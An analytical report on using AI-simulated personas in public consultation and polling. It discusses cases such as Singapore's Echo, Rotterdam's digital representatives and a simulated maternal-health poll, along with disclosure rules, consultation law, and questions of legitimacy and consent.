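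Simulated discussions can produce many reasons without covering a wide range of views. Flechtner found that AI participants mostly elaborated on aspects of a shared position and rarely defended incompatible positions. A long list of arguments could therefore still omit the one that matters most to a group of real opponents. The transcripts also become too long to read if a team runs many discussions. Jang and colleagues recommend an overview that lets readers trace each reason back to its source conversation.

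No validated test yet shows how well simulated discussion does this job. Jang and colleagues point out that the available human benchmarks measure opinions, not arguments. Rountree and Gastil suggest comparing the simulated views with public debate and with interviews of different kinds of people, to look for major gaps. A simple measure would be

Coverage = human arguments that the personas also raised / all arguments that people raised.

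A team would need to calculate this separately for each group, because 90% coverage overall could still leave out everything rural drivers said. It would also have to check the arguments that only the personas raised, some of which might be useful and others false. Real mini-publics could provide the human side of the comparison. At the Shin-Kori session, every small group put a question to each side in each of the four rounds. If the organisers recorded these questions, researchers could count how many a simulated panel also asks.

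## Using a simulated public in policy consultation

eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) claims that governments are increasingly using AI to anticipate how communities will react to policies, but it names no government that does so. Accounts from public bodies themselves are more modest. Singapore's government has built an app for testing announcements, and Rotterdam has tried out personas in discussions among its own staff. In neither case did officials use personas to measure how many people support a policy.

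### Singapore's Echo

In September 2026, GovTech, the Singaporean government's technology agency, described an app called Echo. An officer pastes in a draft announcement, and personas representing different kinds of Singaporeans respond as those people might. The app also checks images, and GovTech gives the example of a British poster from January 2021 that urged people to stay at home during the pandemic. It showed women teaching, cleaning and looking after children, while the only man relaxed on a sofa. The government withdrew it within days.

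Singaporean agencies already test major announcements in focus groups, but these can take months to organise and analyse, so officers can't test every draft. The findings may also stay with the team that commissioned them. GovTech based Echo's personas on transcripts of real focus groups so that their responses can be traced to opinions Singaporeans have expressed. The agency compares the method to red teaming, in which a cybersecurity team attacks its own system to find weaknesses before somebody else does.

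The team tried Echo on a sample announcement that the government would add S$2 billion to a scheme that pays part of the wage increases of workers earning up to S$3,000 a month, for three years. A persona playing a small-business owner objected to the cost, the regulatory burden and the effect on staffing. Another, a "critical intellectual", asked what would change structurally after the three years. GovTech notes that these reactions call for different responses. A clearer account of what employers will receive, and when, might satisfy the business owner. The intellectual's question is about the policy itself, so officers may have to pass it on to the people responsible for the policy.

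Employers had raised the business owner's concerns in earlier focus groups, so Echo repeated a known objection. That is useful if the officers writing the announcement never saw the earlier findings. But the example doesn't show whether real employers would have objected to something else.

GovTech's rule is that personas are for generating hypotheses, not conclusions, and that treating a simulated reaction as evidence of public opinion misuses the tool. The aim is to improve focus groups, not reduce conversations with the public. An officer who has used Echo can ask a focus group about concerns that came up in the simulation.

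### Digital representatives in Rotterdam

Rotterdam's experiment tried to solve a different problem: much of what residents tell a city gets lost before anyone makes a decision. *Filling the Empty Chair* (Blom, 2025), a master's thesis written with the city's innovation centre, gives the example of children who described in detail what they wanted from Rotterdam's future housing. The final report reduced their views to three general recommendations. Blom therefore built "digital representatives", personas that could take part in officials' policy discussions.

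Early versions showed that the personas depend heavily on their source material. Personas based on invented data were limited in a trial about turning parking spaces into terraces. For a playground project, the city's documents left out too much of what residents had said. Personas based on a documentary about one neighbourhood worked better. For the main test, Blom interviewed 12 young adults for about half an hour each, and a language model turned the raw transcripts into profiles. One profile was of Eva, a 26-year-old freelance writer and illustrator who wants a quiet place to work outside her home.

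The policy question was whether the city's 39 neighbourhood hubs, where residents can consult municipal staff, should also offer something for young people. Blom held four sessions with about seven civil servants each. The participants first chatted with the personas individually, then discussed the hubs as a group for half an hour. During the discussion, software transcribed what they said and the personas replied aloud, each in its own voice. Blom decided when the personas spoke.

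The personas influenced the discussions. One, called Daan, objected that the group was concentrating on organised activities when he needed a quiet, professional workplace. The civil servants recognised this need and took it into account. In another exchange, they doubted that social activities and quiet work could share a building until a persona argued that a careful layout would allow both. Personas seemed to have more influence when participants could chat with them beforehand, and spoken replies drew stronger reactions than text.

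Some participants also complained that the personas were repetitive, and one asked how to reach a decision when all six perspectives counted equally. Another suggested that the personas first agree on a compromise, but then officials would no longer see the disagreement they had to resolve. Participants made remarks to the personas that they would probably not have made to residents. Blom considers this freedom an advantage, but officials who make such remarks only to personas don't find out how residents would reply. Civil servants who often met residents were more critical of the personas than those who rarely did, and some worried that colleagues would stop going into neighbourhoods.

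Because Blom recruited the interviewees from his own social network, the personas represented a narrow group. He also conducted the interviews, built the system, ran the sessions and analysed the results. He thought the personas' answers generally matched the interviews, but recommends checking this systematically. No comparison group read the transcripts or met the 12 young people instead, so we can't tell whether the personas conveyed their views better than a cheaper method would have. The civil servants also knew little about the question beforehand, which may have made them easier to persuade.

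### Research projects and vendors' claims

Some other work is still at the research stage. The National University of Singapore's *Computational Social Simulations for Aiding Policy Design* describes a publicly funded project that runs from July 2026 to June 2031. The project aims to help governments communicate policies and adapt them to public feedback.

Companies make larger claims. Roytburg (2026) reports in Fortune that Aaru simulated the voters in New York's mayoral primary, using data such as credit-card purchases and food-delivery orders, and came within 2,000 votes of the final count. Even if the claim is right, it is weak evidence that a simulation could show a city who objects to a parking charge. Polls already cover election candidates, and a total can be accurate even when the figures for individual groups are wrong.

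It's hard to find out how widely such simulations are used in politics. John Hagner, a Democratic pollster, said in Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* that if campaigns were using them, they were "keeping it incredibly quiet".

A public body considering a vendor's product can test it first. eWEEK describes a framework for this from the Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic's partner in the public constitution. The tester gives a model a group's demographics and its answers to earlier questions, and the model predicts the distribution of the group's answers to a new policy question. The tester then compares the prediction with real people's answers. The framework measures only accuracy and does not address whether a government should use the result.

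### A poll with no respondents

On 19 March 2026, Heartland Forward, a non-profit in Arkansas, launched a campaign to halve the number of American women who die from pregnancy or childbirth. It had commissioned Aaru to simulate the public's views. Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) presents the results as the answers of "respondents" and reports that 88% of Americans consider maternal mortality a serious problem and 78.8% support more federal funding. Only a note at the end explains that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals built from demographic and behavioural data. The note also claims that this approach, unlike traditional polling, isn't subject to factors such as bias.

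Heartland Forward (2026) declared "A Clear National Mandate" in its press release. It mentioned a "simulation-based polling methodology", but described this as "surveying general-population adults".

Some of the results concern experiences that personas can't have. Nearly 60% of the simulated respondents reported that they or someone close to them had suffered complications during pregnancy or childbirth, and in rural areas the figure was 67.7%. The press release presented this as what Americans report, although the answers came from personas. A health department that used the rural figure to decide where to open a clinic would be relying on a model's guess when it could check medical records or ask women.

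Axios covered the campaign the same day, in the article that said most people trust their doctors and nurses but did not at first mention the simulation. The corrected version, Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026), calls Aaru "an AI simulation research firm" and has an editor's note about the change. But it still reports what the findings "show" about people's trust, and readers have to infer that nobody was interviewed. The majorities were also narrow, at 52.6% for physicians and 52.1% for nurses. An error of 3 points would eliminate both, and the average error of Pew's digital twins was 12 points.

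The numbers then spread without the note at the end of the document. Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (31 March 2026) repeated the 88% figure and attributed it to the non-profit. A missing label does most harm here, because a legislator who hears that 88% of Americans are concerned has little reason to look up the method. Tangermann's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say* cites Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht's warning in the New York Times that simulated polls could influence public opinion instead of just reporting it.

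Heartland Forward at least disclosed the simulation. In August 2026, the firm Median Strategies admitted that it had faked polls in two prominent American election races, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026). *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that the mayor of Los Angeles cited a new poll as evidence that her campaign was gaining momentum, shortly before the company behind it retracted its numbers. Nothing suggests that the firm used personas. But a reader who sees only a percentage can't tell whether it was surveyed, simulated or made up, so a label has to include enough detail for somebody to check it.

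### Rules for disclosure

The polling profession reacted quickly. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) announced that the site, which averages American polls, would exclude any poll with simulated respondents, even if it also includes real ones. One reason is that averaging works partly because different pollsters make different mistakes. Simulations often draw on the same text and earlier polls, so they may share mistakes. If pollsters also start to include simulated answers, later simulations will learn from earlier ones. *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026) reports that Pew does not use AI to simulate public opinion either. Pew studied digital twins later that year, but only to test the method.

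The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for pollsters in the United States, amended its code in June 2026. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) counts only human beings as participants and respondents. Under the code, researchers must identify any cases they created with AI and should not call such data a "poll" or a "survey".

The code also requires researchers to disclose the following when they release results:

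- who paid for the research and who carried it out
- the exact wording of the questions and of any instructions, including those given to chatbots
- whether the sample came from random selection, volunteers, AI or a combination
- how they generated any simulated responses
- the number of human responses
- which tasks AI performed, and at which steps researchers checked its output
- the limitations of the design, including those of the AI tools

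AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) includes among the changes the number of human responses and an explanation of how researchers created an artificial sample. The number of human responses may be the most useful item for an ordinary reader, and for the maternal health study it would apparently have been zero. That study came out three months before the amendment, but under the current code both "poll" and "respondents" would be wrong.

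AAPOR expects all opinion researchers to follow its code, but it can't compel a company or city that isn't a member. A public body can write the same requirements into its contracts. Under the code, researchers also agree to correct clients' factual misrepresentations of their results. A vendor that had accepted this duty would have to object if a mayor called its simulation a poll.

### From framing the options to explaining the decision

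At the start of a consultation, an authority decides which options to present. Personas can suggest alternatives, identify groups that a policy might affect, and question assumptions, as Echo's critical intellectual did. A suggestion that proves sound when checked is useful even if it came from a persona. But personas can't supply facts that only local people know, so the authority also has to ask local people and organisations what it has left out before it settles on the options.

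Personas are most useful for testing wording. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), an AAPOR task force report, covers AI in every phase of survey work, from question design onwards. Ricottone's notes on the report, which have the same title, list testing a questionnaire before it goes out as one of three uses of simulated respondents. Personas can catch an ambiguous phrase, an offensive picture, or a question that sends car owners to the section for people without cars. However, they are poor judges of whether a text is easy to understand because, like Pew's twins, they tend to know more than real people do. A leaflet about the car ban that a persona understands may still confuse many real drivers, so a few drivers should read it too.

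Only people should answer when the authority gathers views. Pereira and Xing point out that someone may support a policy at first and raise a different concern when asked to think further. Singapore's feedback unit, REACH, holds dialogues and focus groups as well as surveys, partly to hear such second thoughts. An interviewer can ask a persona a follow-up question, but the reply is another prediction. Staff can still use personas to prepare for this stage, for example by practising their questions on them. To find out who is missing, staff need only compare respondents with the census, and then visit or call those who haven't responded.

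Analysing the responses doesn't require personas. A language model can sort thousands of real comments by theme, and staff can check its work against the originals. If an authority has simulated answers from an earlier stage, it should keep them in a separate file. Suppose 300 people respond to a consultation and 30% of them support the proposal, while 60% of 700 personas support it. Anyone who merges the files will report 1,000 responses and 51% support, even though 210 of the 300 people oppose the proposal.

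Officials making a decision may want to question a persona about a group's concerns, as in Rotterdam. Its answers can remind them of something residents said, provided they can trace each statement to an interview, but can't show whether residents would accept a compromise. If a persona's objection could change the decision, officials should first check whether it is true and whether anyone affected by the policy shares it.

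Finally, the authority explains its decision to the people who took part, who want to know what happened to their comments. Personas can read a draft of the explanation and point out objections that it hasn't answered. Blom hoped that digital representatives might also help a city to communicate its decisions to residents, but he didn't test this. If a simulation influenced the decision, the authority should explain how.

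### Whom the law requires an authority to hear

In Britain, the basic rules for a lawful consultation come from *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*, a 1985 case about school closures. The Supreme Court endorsed them in 2014. Under these Gunning principles, an authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow them adequate time, and conscientiously take their responses into account.

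The principles are older than language models, but they suggest where a simulation would be safe. Officials can test a draft on personas and still consult at a formative stage, as long as the options stay open. If they have already made up their minds because a simulation showed majority support, a later consultation is only a formality. An authority that relies on simulated results as a reason for its proposal would probably have to explain them well enough for people to challenge them. Residents still need the same time to read a proposal and reply, even if the simulation takes only minutes.

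In the 2014 case, Haringey, another London borough, had consulted residents about reducing support for people who struggled to pay local tax. The court found the consultation unlawful because the council had not told people about other ways of covering the shortfall, such as raising the tax or using its reserves. Personas might have noticed that these options were missing, but asking 10,000 of them about the flawed document would not have made the consultation lawful.

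British authorities don't have to consult on everything. A duty to consult can come from a statute, a promise, an established practice, or the unfairness of not consulting in a particular case. Where there is no duty, an authority may be free to decide without hearing from anyone, and it can use personas as it would use any other research, though calling this a consultation would mislead people.

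Under the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency that plans a new rule generally has to publish a notice and let "interested persons" submit written "data, views, or arguments". It then has to consider the relevant material and publish a statement of the rule's basis and purpose. Courts also expect it to respond to significant comments. Some kinds of rules are exempt, and the act doesn't apply to cities, which follow state and local law.

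Under the act, a "person" can be an individual, a company, an association or another organisation, so a persona has no right to comment. But an organisation could include a simulation in its own comment. That would count as one comment, and the agency would judge the simulation as evidence. Submitting 10,000 simulated answers, each under an invented name, would deceive the agency. It might also gain the organisation little, because notice and comment isn't a vote, and an agency has to address a strong argument even if only one person makes it.

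The agency could run its own simulation, but if it relied on the results, it would generally have to disclose them so that the public could criticise the method. Officials may also investigate a good objection from a persona. The objection has no legal standing as a response, but the problem it describes may be real. eWEEK similarly argues that simulated publics must not replace the public input that statutes require, and that communities should be able to contest and correct how a model represents them.

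### A city's parking charge

Suppose an English city council wants to charge £2 an hour for parking on central streets after 6 pm, when it is now free. To introduce the charge, the council generally has to publish a proposed traffic order, give anyone at least 21 days to object, and consider the objections.

In the acceptable version, the council tests its leaflet and questionnaire before publishing them. It builds 12 personas from transcripts of its earlier focus groups on transport. A persona based on a care worker objects that she would have to pay at every client's home. Another asks whether the charge applies on Sundays, which the leaflet doesn't mention. A third complains that restaurant staff can't go home by bus because the last one leaves before they finish. Council staff check the timetables and find this is true of only one route in five. They add the Sunday hours to the leaflet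 and a permit for care workers to the options. They also contact care agencies and restaurants to make sure real workers hear about the proposal. The council then consults for eight weeks and counts only responses from people and organisations.

In the unacceptable version, the council receives 900 responses to its consultation, 68% of them against the charge. It then pays a company to simulate 10,000 residents, and 58% of the personas are in favour. The council reports that most residents support the charge, with a margin of error of 1 point, and dismisses the 900 responses as unrepresentative.

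The written objections may well be unrepresentative, since people who dislike a charge are more likely to write in. But the simulation doesn't solve this problem, because its 1-point margin covers only the chance variation among 10,000 simulated answers. If the simulation overstates support by 12 points, real support is 46%. The council could get a more reliable figure by surveying 400 randomly chosen residents, with a margin of error of about 5 points. It would still have to consider the objections themselves, because majority support for the charge wouldn't solve a care worker's problem with it.

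The council should publish a notice about the acceptable test too, as part of the consultation documents. AAPOR's list covers most of what the notice needs. The council should add how often it ran the test, as Rountree and Gastil recommend for simulated deliberations, and what it changed as a result. The notice could read as follows:

> Before this consultation, the council used AI to test its leaflet and questionnaire. On 4 and 5 May, a language model (name and version) answered as 12 invented residents. This was not a poll or a survey, and it included no human responses. Council staff wrote the profiles from transcripts of four focus groups held last year, whose members agreed to this use. Nobody under 25 took part in those groups, so the test may have missed young people's concerns. We ran the test three times, and two members of staff checked the answers. We did not compare them with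 answers from real residents. Our website has the instructions and all the answers, without details that could identify members of the focus groups. Because of the test, we added the Sunday hours to the leaflet and a permit for care workers to the options. We will not count any of the simulated answers as responses to this consultation or use them to estimate support for the charge. You can respond until 30 June. We would also like to know if the test missed or misrepresented a concern of yours.

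If a company runs the test, the council has to secure the right to publish this information before signing the contract. Otherwise, the company could treat its model, its instructions or the source of its profiles as trade secrets, and the council could not complete the notice.

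## Legitimacy and consent

The parking notice promises that the council won't count any simulated answer as a response. If the risk of error were the only reason for that promise, the council could drop it once simulations became accurate enough. Critics who object on grounds of legitimacy think the promise should stand however accurate the simulation becomes. A decision is legitimate in this sense if people have reason to accept it as properly made, even when they disagree with it. The argument runs as follows:

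1. A public consultation gives a decision part of its legitimacy because the people affected can speak for themselves, object, and hold somebody to account for the outcome.
2. A persona can't do any of this for them. It answers when the organiser runs it, and it can't complain, go to court or vote.
3. More accurate answers would not give a persona these abilities.
4. Therefore, even a perfectly accurate simulation can't supply this part of a decision's legitimacy.

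The conclusion is limited. Consultations also bring in information, and a simulation might provide some of that.

### A simulation with no errors

Jarrett and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained language models to write critiques in place of the participants in a group decision. *Habermolt* (2026), a proposal for delegating deliberation to AI, summarises the study's criterion for a perfect representative as reaching the same collective outcome that the person would have reached.

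Suppose the council had such a representative for every adult in the city. When asked about the £2 parking charge, each persona would give exactly the answer, reasons and objections that its resident would give. The council would then know everything about current opinion that it could have learned from a consultation with full turnout.

When a council consults AI personas and one modelled on a care worker objects to a proposal, the care worker herself has not objected. She doesn't know that the council asked a question, so she can't add to the persona's answer, ask what became of it, or notice if the final report leaves it out. The council has the text of an objection but has made no commitment to answer her. Even a perfect prediction of her answer would not change this, just as a bank that could predict perfectly which customers would sign a loan agreement would still need their signatures.

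A resident can vote against the councillors at the next election, so the simulation doesn't remove all accountability. But an election covers years of decisions at once, and she is unlikely to punish anyone for ignoring an objection she never knew about.

Someone who thinks that only results matter will reject the first premise and say that nothing of value is missing if the perfect simulation leads to the same charge with the same exemptions. That position is coherent, but it requires the simulation to predict more than residents' current opinions. During a real consultation, the care worker might talk to her neighbours, check a bus timetable and change her mind. The simulation would have to predict that change even though the consultation never took place. The council also couldn't know that the simulation was free of error without asking the residents, which is the work it was supposed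 to save.

### Resemblance without authorisation

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished four views of representation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out. *Formalistic* representation concerns how someone gets the right to act for others (authorisation) and how those others can make the representative answer for it (accountability). *Descriptive* representation is the resemblance between representatives and the people they represent, as when a parliament has the same mix of people as the country. *Symbolic* representation depends on what the representative means to the people represented, as with a monarch. *Substantive* representation concerns what the representative does for them. Agnew and colleagues quote Pitkin's definition of it as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them".

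A simulated public without errors would provide descriptive representation, at least of opinions. It would lack authorisation and accountability, because residents did not appoint the personas and cannot dismiss them. It also would not provide substantive representation by itself, because the officials who read its answers decide whether to act on them.

Many accepted representatives would also fail part of this test. Nobody elects the head of a disability charity or the members of a mini-public. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* points out that unelected representatives who create their own constituency face neither the authorisation nor the accountability that elections are meant to provide. So the lack of an election can't be the whole problem with personas.

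Disabled people can hear what a charity claims on their behalf and contradict it in public. The members of a mini-public are residents themselves, and each can refuse to sign its report. But residents can contradict a persona only if the organiser publishes its answers. *Justice After Identity* (2026) calls synthetic representation without voice or accountability "technocratic ventriloquism". It argues that affected people must be able to correct how a model represents them, contest how much weight it gives to each view, and take part in the institutions that act on its advice. A council could partly meet the first two conditions by publishing its personas' answers and inviting corrections, but it can meet the third only by involving real people.

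### The powers that participants lose

Agnew and colleagues distinguish practical obstacles to replacing people with models from intrinsic ones. Models produce false information, reflect outdated attitudes and represent minority opinions poorly, but better models might overcome all of these problems. However good the model, replacing people would still conflict with what they call representation and inclusion. They take these ideas partly from Sherry Arnstein, who argued in 1969 that genuine participation has to redistribute power to people who lack it.

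Even people who only label data or answer questionnaires have some power over a project. They can withhold their data, opt out, express discontent or resist. When a model replaces them, some of these powers pass to the developer and others disappear. For example, a participant who thinks a study is unethical can go to a regulator or a newspaper, but Agnew and colleagues see no equivalent for a simulated participant.

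This loss is more serious when the participants had more power. Someone answering a ten-minute survey can do little except stop, so replacing her takes little away. A residents' panel that can block a housing plan has much more to lose. Agnew and colleagues acknowledge that much of what organisations call participation is shallow. Their objection is therefore strong against replacing a consultation, especially one that the law requires, but weak against using personas to find an ambiguous question in a survey.

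A community may choose to let AI personas take its place, but the organiser has to ask it first. Its members should help set the agenda, monitor whether the personas reflect their concerns, and have ways to object and seek redress. The organiser would still need to spend a good deal of time with real people to meet these conditions, so legitimate substitution would save less money than its supporters expect.

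### What accurate representatives would do to democratic values

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, also set accuracy aside and ask whether AI representatives would be desirable if they worked well. They consider six values. Equality, authorisation and participation matter for their own sake. The other three are practical benefits: conciliation gives the losers a reason to accept the outcome, transformation changes people's preferences as they deal with one another, and collective intelligence leads to better decisions.

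Lazar and Manuali begin by conceding that politicians often represent their voters badly, and that an AI agent could surely be more faithful to one person's preferences. Combined with a fair voting rule, such agents might provide some of the benefits of direct participation for no more effort than voting takes now. Lazar and Manuali say the experiment is worth running.

Critics object that people can't develop civic virtue by delegating politics to a machine. An agent trained on a person's earlier answers, they argue, treats her preferences as fixed, and even if she could update them, she would never meet the people who disagree with her. They also argue that the agents would leave out political contests, which bring out information that nobody would otherwise have looked for and give some people the chance to propose something new.

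Conciliation is harder to check than a majority vote. Someone who loses a vote can see how she lost, but if a language model combines everybody's opinions into one statement, nobody can inspect or reproduce the step that went against her. A council could avoid this by counting the personas' votes instead. But if a resident on the losing side asked why her persona had voted as it did, the council would have no better explanation than the output of a model.

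Lazar and Manuali doubt that AI agents would be as varied in their thinking as the people they represent. Perfectly accurate agents would remove that worry, but people would still lose the chance to participate and to have contact with their opponents. The argument therefore mostly supports the conclusion that accuracy isn't enough for legitimacy.

### Skewed consultations, ordinary polls and developers who ask nobody

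Defenders of simulated publics can reply that critics compare a simulation with an ideal consultation. In a real one, the respondents select themselves, and officials may ignore the responses or lose their detail, as with the children's wishes for housing in Rotterdam. A resident who never hears of a consultation has no more say in it than in a simulation, but a perfect simulation would at least give her opinion its proper weight.

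This argument about information is a good reason to run a simulation beside a consultation, but not to replace the consultation with one. If the simulation has been checked against real people, it can warn officials that the written responses lean too far one way. But people whom an authority ignores in a real consultation know what they told it, and can use that in a complaint or in court. A council that has already made up its mind loses little legitimacy by replacing its sham consultation with personas, because the consultation had little to begin with, but residents lose their evidence that the council ignored them.

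Another reply is that ordinary polls don't authorise anybody either. Nobody elects the 1,000 people in a poll, and they can't control how a government uses the result, yet few people think it is illegitimate for governments to commission polls. This reply succeeds within its limits, because a simulation with no errors would be as good as a poll as evidence of what people think. It holds for every use in which an official would otherwise have looked at a poll or guessed, such as choosing between two leaflets or anticipating the reaction to an announcement. The remaining objections to those uses are error and concealment. Ma and colleagues describe "proxy citizens" similarly, as an addition to existing feedback that reduces the need for constant surveys.

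The comparison with polls can't rescue a simulated consultation, because even a poll of real residents doesn't replace a consultation.

The last reply concerns AI companies, which usually have no legal duty to consult anyone about their chatbots' values. The realistic alternative to a simulated public may therefore be a few employees deciding by themselves, and personas could alert them to objections they would have missed. Lazar and Manuali also accept that equality and authorisation matter much more for the coercive power of the state than for a chatbot's conversational norms. These points justify using simulated raters and simulated drafting as internal checks. Such checks may make the company's decision better informed, but the company still makes it and can't present its constitution as the public's. The kind of ratification Abiri proposes would need real voters.

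The reply also depends on the claim that the developer would otherwise ask nobody. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about 1,000 people, so asking is possible. Cheap personas might even lead a company to stop asking people.

### Representatives that people appoint themselves

Another answer to the legitimacy objection is to let people appoint their own AI representatives. In *One Person, One Bot* (2025), each citizen "employs" AI delegates much as a client hires a lawyer. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis, studies personal twins that would let people express preferences in more detail than a choice between parties allows. *Habermolt* gives a practical reason for delegating, which is that limited attention restricts how many deliberations people can join.

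If the care worker tells her own agent to object to the parking charge, she has objected, just as she would have through a solicitor, because she authorised the agent and can correct or dismiss it. This answers the second premise of the argument, but only for agents that people control. The comparison doesn't apply to a council's simulated public, because the council or its contractor built the personas.

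The losses that Lazar and Manuali describe would also remain, and they conclude that AI political representatives seem a bad idea on first principles. Jarrett and colleagues intend the representatives they trained for simulation, such as testing how a decision procedure might work, and not as "substitutes for human accountability in decision-making". They also warn that their training copies people's biases and doesn't reward truthfulness.

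### Consent to a digital twin

A simulation uses information about people who may not have agreed to that use, even if nobody mistakes the simulation for a consultation. Consent is easiest to examine when each persona copies one identifiable person.

Park and colleagues worked with their university's ethics board for more than six months on the 1,052 interview-based twins. They told participants that pseudonyms would replace their names but that details of their lives and political views might still leak. They also explained that later models might infer more from an interview than current ones can. Participants can withdraw at any time, even after completing the study, and the researchers promised to tell them about changes in the models that affect their privacy.

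The participants' consent covers only academic research, so a ministry would have to ask them again before using their AI twins. The right to withdraw lets a participant keep her twin out of future studies, but it doesn't by itself let her see or correct the twin's answers.

Withdrawing from a study has less effect once the data are public. Anyone can download the survey answers in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), along with code for simulating the people who gave them, and a participant who changes her mind can't recall those copies. Columbia University's ethics board approved both the studies that Peng and colleagues ran on these participants and the creation of their digital twins. That approval concerns the protection of people in research and doesn't give a government permission to treat the twins as the public.

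In Europe, data-protection law adds rights that don't depend on the consent form. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain has largely kept, covers information about any identifiable person. A record with a pseudonym in place of a name is still covered if somebody can link it to the person. Information about health, religion and political opinions receives extra protection. An organisation must say why it collects the data and generally can't reuse them for an incompatible purpose, though scientific research has more freedom. People can ask to see their data and have mistakes corrected. They can also withdraw consent, but this doesn't make earlier uses unlawful.

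The answers a model generates for a twin may be personal data too. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are the candidate's personal data, because opinions and assessments can be information about a person. A court could apply the same reasoning to a record that an identifiable woman's twin supports the car ban. If she opposes the ban, she would then have grounds to demand a correction.

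A city that builds digital twins of its residents often can't rely on their consent, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given and people may not feel free to refuse a public authority. The city's legal basis for using their data would more likely be a task that the law assigns to it. Residents would then have a right to object, though the city could sometimes override their objections.

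### Consent to pooled data

For their test against the Shin-Kori panel, Jang and colleagues used records that the official committee had released without names or contact details. The people behind these records agreed in 2017 to answer a survey about two reactors, years before researchers began to build language-model personas, so they could hardly have agreed to be made into personas.

An ethics-board-approved study of how well simulated deliberation works is reasonably close to what a survey respondent might expect. Using the same personas to decide on a new power station would be much further from what they might expect. Jang and colleagues say their results are a reason not to let simulated participants stand in for the public in policy decisions.

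Once data are truly anonymous, the GDPR and its rights to correct, object and withdraw no longer apply. Removing names may not make data anonymous, since only one person in a small province might match a particular age, occupation and party. Interview and focus-group transcripts are even harder to anonymise because people describe their families, jobs and illnesses. If the data remain personal, using them for research and statistics is easier to justify than using them to make decisions about individuals. For example, a city could more easily justify testing a leaflet on pooled personas than using a persona to judge a particular driver's application for a parking permit.

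Pooling also makes correction difficult. If a persona combines what five shop owners said in a focus group, none of the five can point to an answer and say that it misquotes her. The organiser may also be unable to find and remove one person's contribution.

The organiser should therefore ask for consent before the interview or focus group. The form should explain that an AI may use participants' words to answer questions they were never asked, and say which kinds of decision those answers may inform. It should also give a deadline for withdrawing a transcript. Afterwards, the organiser could invite the five shop owners to review the combined persona together. If the respondents to an old survey can no longer be reached, a public body can limit itself to uses they would probably have expected.

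### Groups whose members were never asked

*An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation Based on Large Language Model Decision Making* (2026) uses no individual records. The researchers assigned attributes such as income, education and race to their simulated people at random, in the proportions published for each census area. They concluded that the study didn't need informed consent because it involved no real human subjects and nobody could be identified.

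This is reasonable as a statement about privacy. But the members of the simulated groups never consented, and they could not have refused, since answering the census is compulsory in many countries. They also have no data rights to exercise, because the simulation contains no data about any individual. Yet its output includes claims about how poor people or members of a racial group behave during an epidemic, and a health department could act on those claims. If the claims misrepresent a group, they can affect every member of it. The researchers warn against using such simulations to reinforce discriminatory assumptions about whether marginalised communities follow health advice.

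Some communities claim collective control over data about them because individual consent can't protect interests that belong to a group. Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have a right to govern data about their members, lands and cultures. The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Removing names from the data does not meet the demand for collective control, because the interest at stake belongs to the people as a whole.

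In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood samples for what they understood to be diabetes research. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. In 2010, Arizona State University settled with members of the tribe, paid them $700,000 and returned the samples. The origin studies concerned all the tribe's members, including those who had never given blood, because they conflicted with the tribe's own account of where it comes from. The answers of a persona told to respond as a Havasupai woman would likewise be claims about people who had never taken part in the project.

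Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, states should consult the peoples concerned "through their own representative institutions" to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting measures that may affect them. Personas can't be such institutions. The declaration isn't binding by itself, and its legal force varies between countries, but a government that accepts it would have to ask a people's own institutions for permission before simulating its members, and accept a refusal.

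Leaders who give collective consent may not speak for everyone in their community, and their refusal could leave it out of research that would help it. Most groups in a simulated public, such as women over 60 or rural commuters, have no institution that could consent for them. An organiser can instead show the personas to associations and ordinary members of the group, publish their criticisms, and drop any persona they reject. This lets people object, but it is weaker than consent because the organiser chooses whom to ask.

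### Agents that people helped to design

Letting people inspect and correct their own personas might seem to solve the problems of consent and authorisation together. Fell tested this arrangement in the July 2026 study of home-energy agents mentioned earlier.

The participants first completed a survey about their values, personality, home and finances. GPT-5 used the answers to write a description of each person, which the participant corrected and extended in an interview of up to an hour. The participant and the agent then responded to the same scenarios, such as a cheaper tariff that cuts off power to cookers and kettles on winter evenings. When an agent got its participant badly wrong, GPT-5 revised the description and, if time allowed, tried again. Afterwards, the participants answered a survey with five new scenarios, and the agents answered the same questions separately.

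In that survey, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. One somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. But the agents' answers matched people's well mainly in scenarios where people largely agreed with one another, so an agent needed little information about the person it represented. No agent chose a neutral answer, though some people did, and the agents were more likely to support or oppose a proposal strongly. When asked to choose a discount between 0 and 10 pence per unit of electricity, people gave widely different figures, while the agents' figures clustered around the middle.

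The errors sometimes leaned in one direction. In a scenario about slowing electric car charging when renewable power is scarce, every agent that took the opposite side from its person supported the restriction. The people who opposed it worried about needing their car urgently, while the agents focused on the benefits to the grid. Correcting one answer could also cause a new error. All the agents had supported discounted energy for people on benefits, so Fell had to tell one of them that its person preferred other kinds of help. That agent then opposed a related proposal in the final survey, but the person was neutral.

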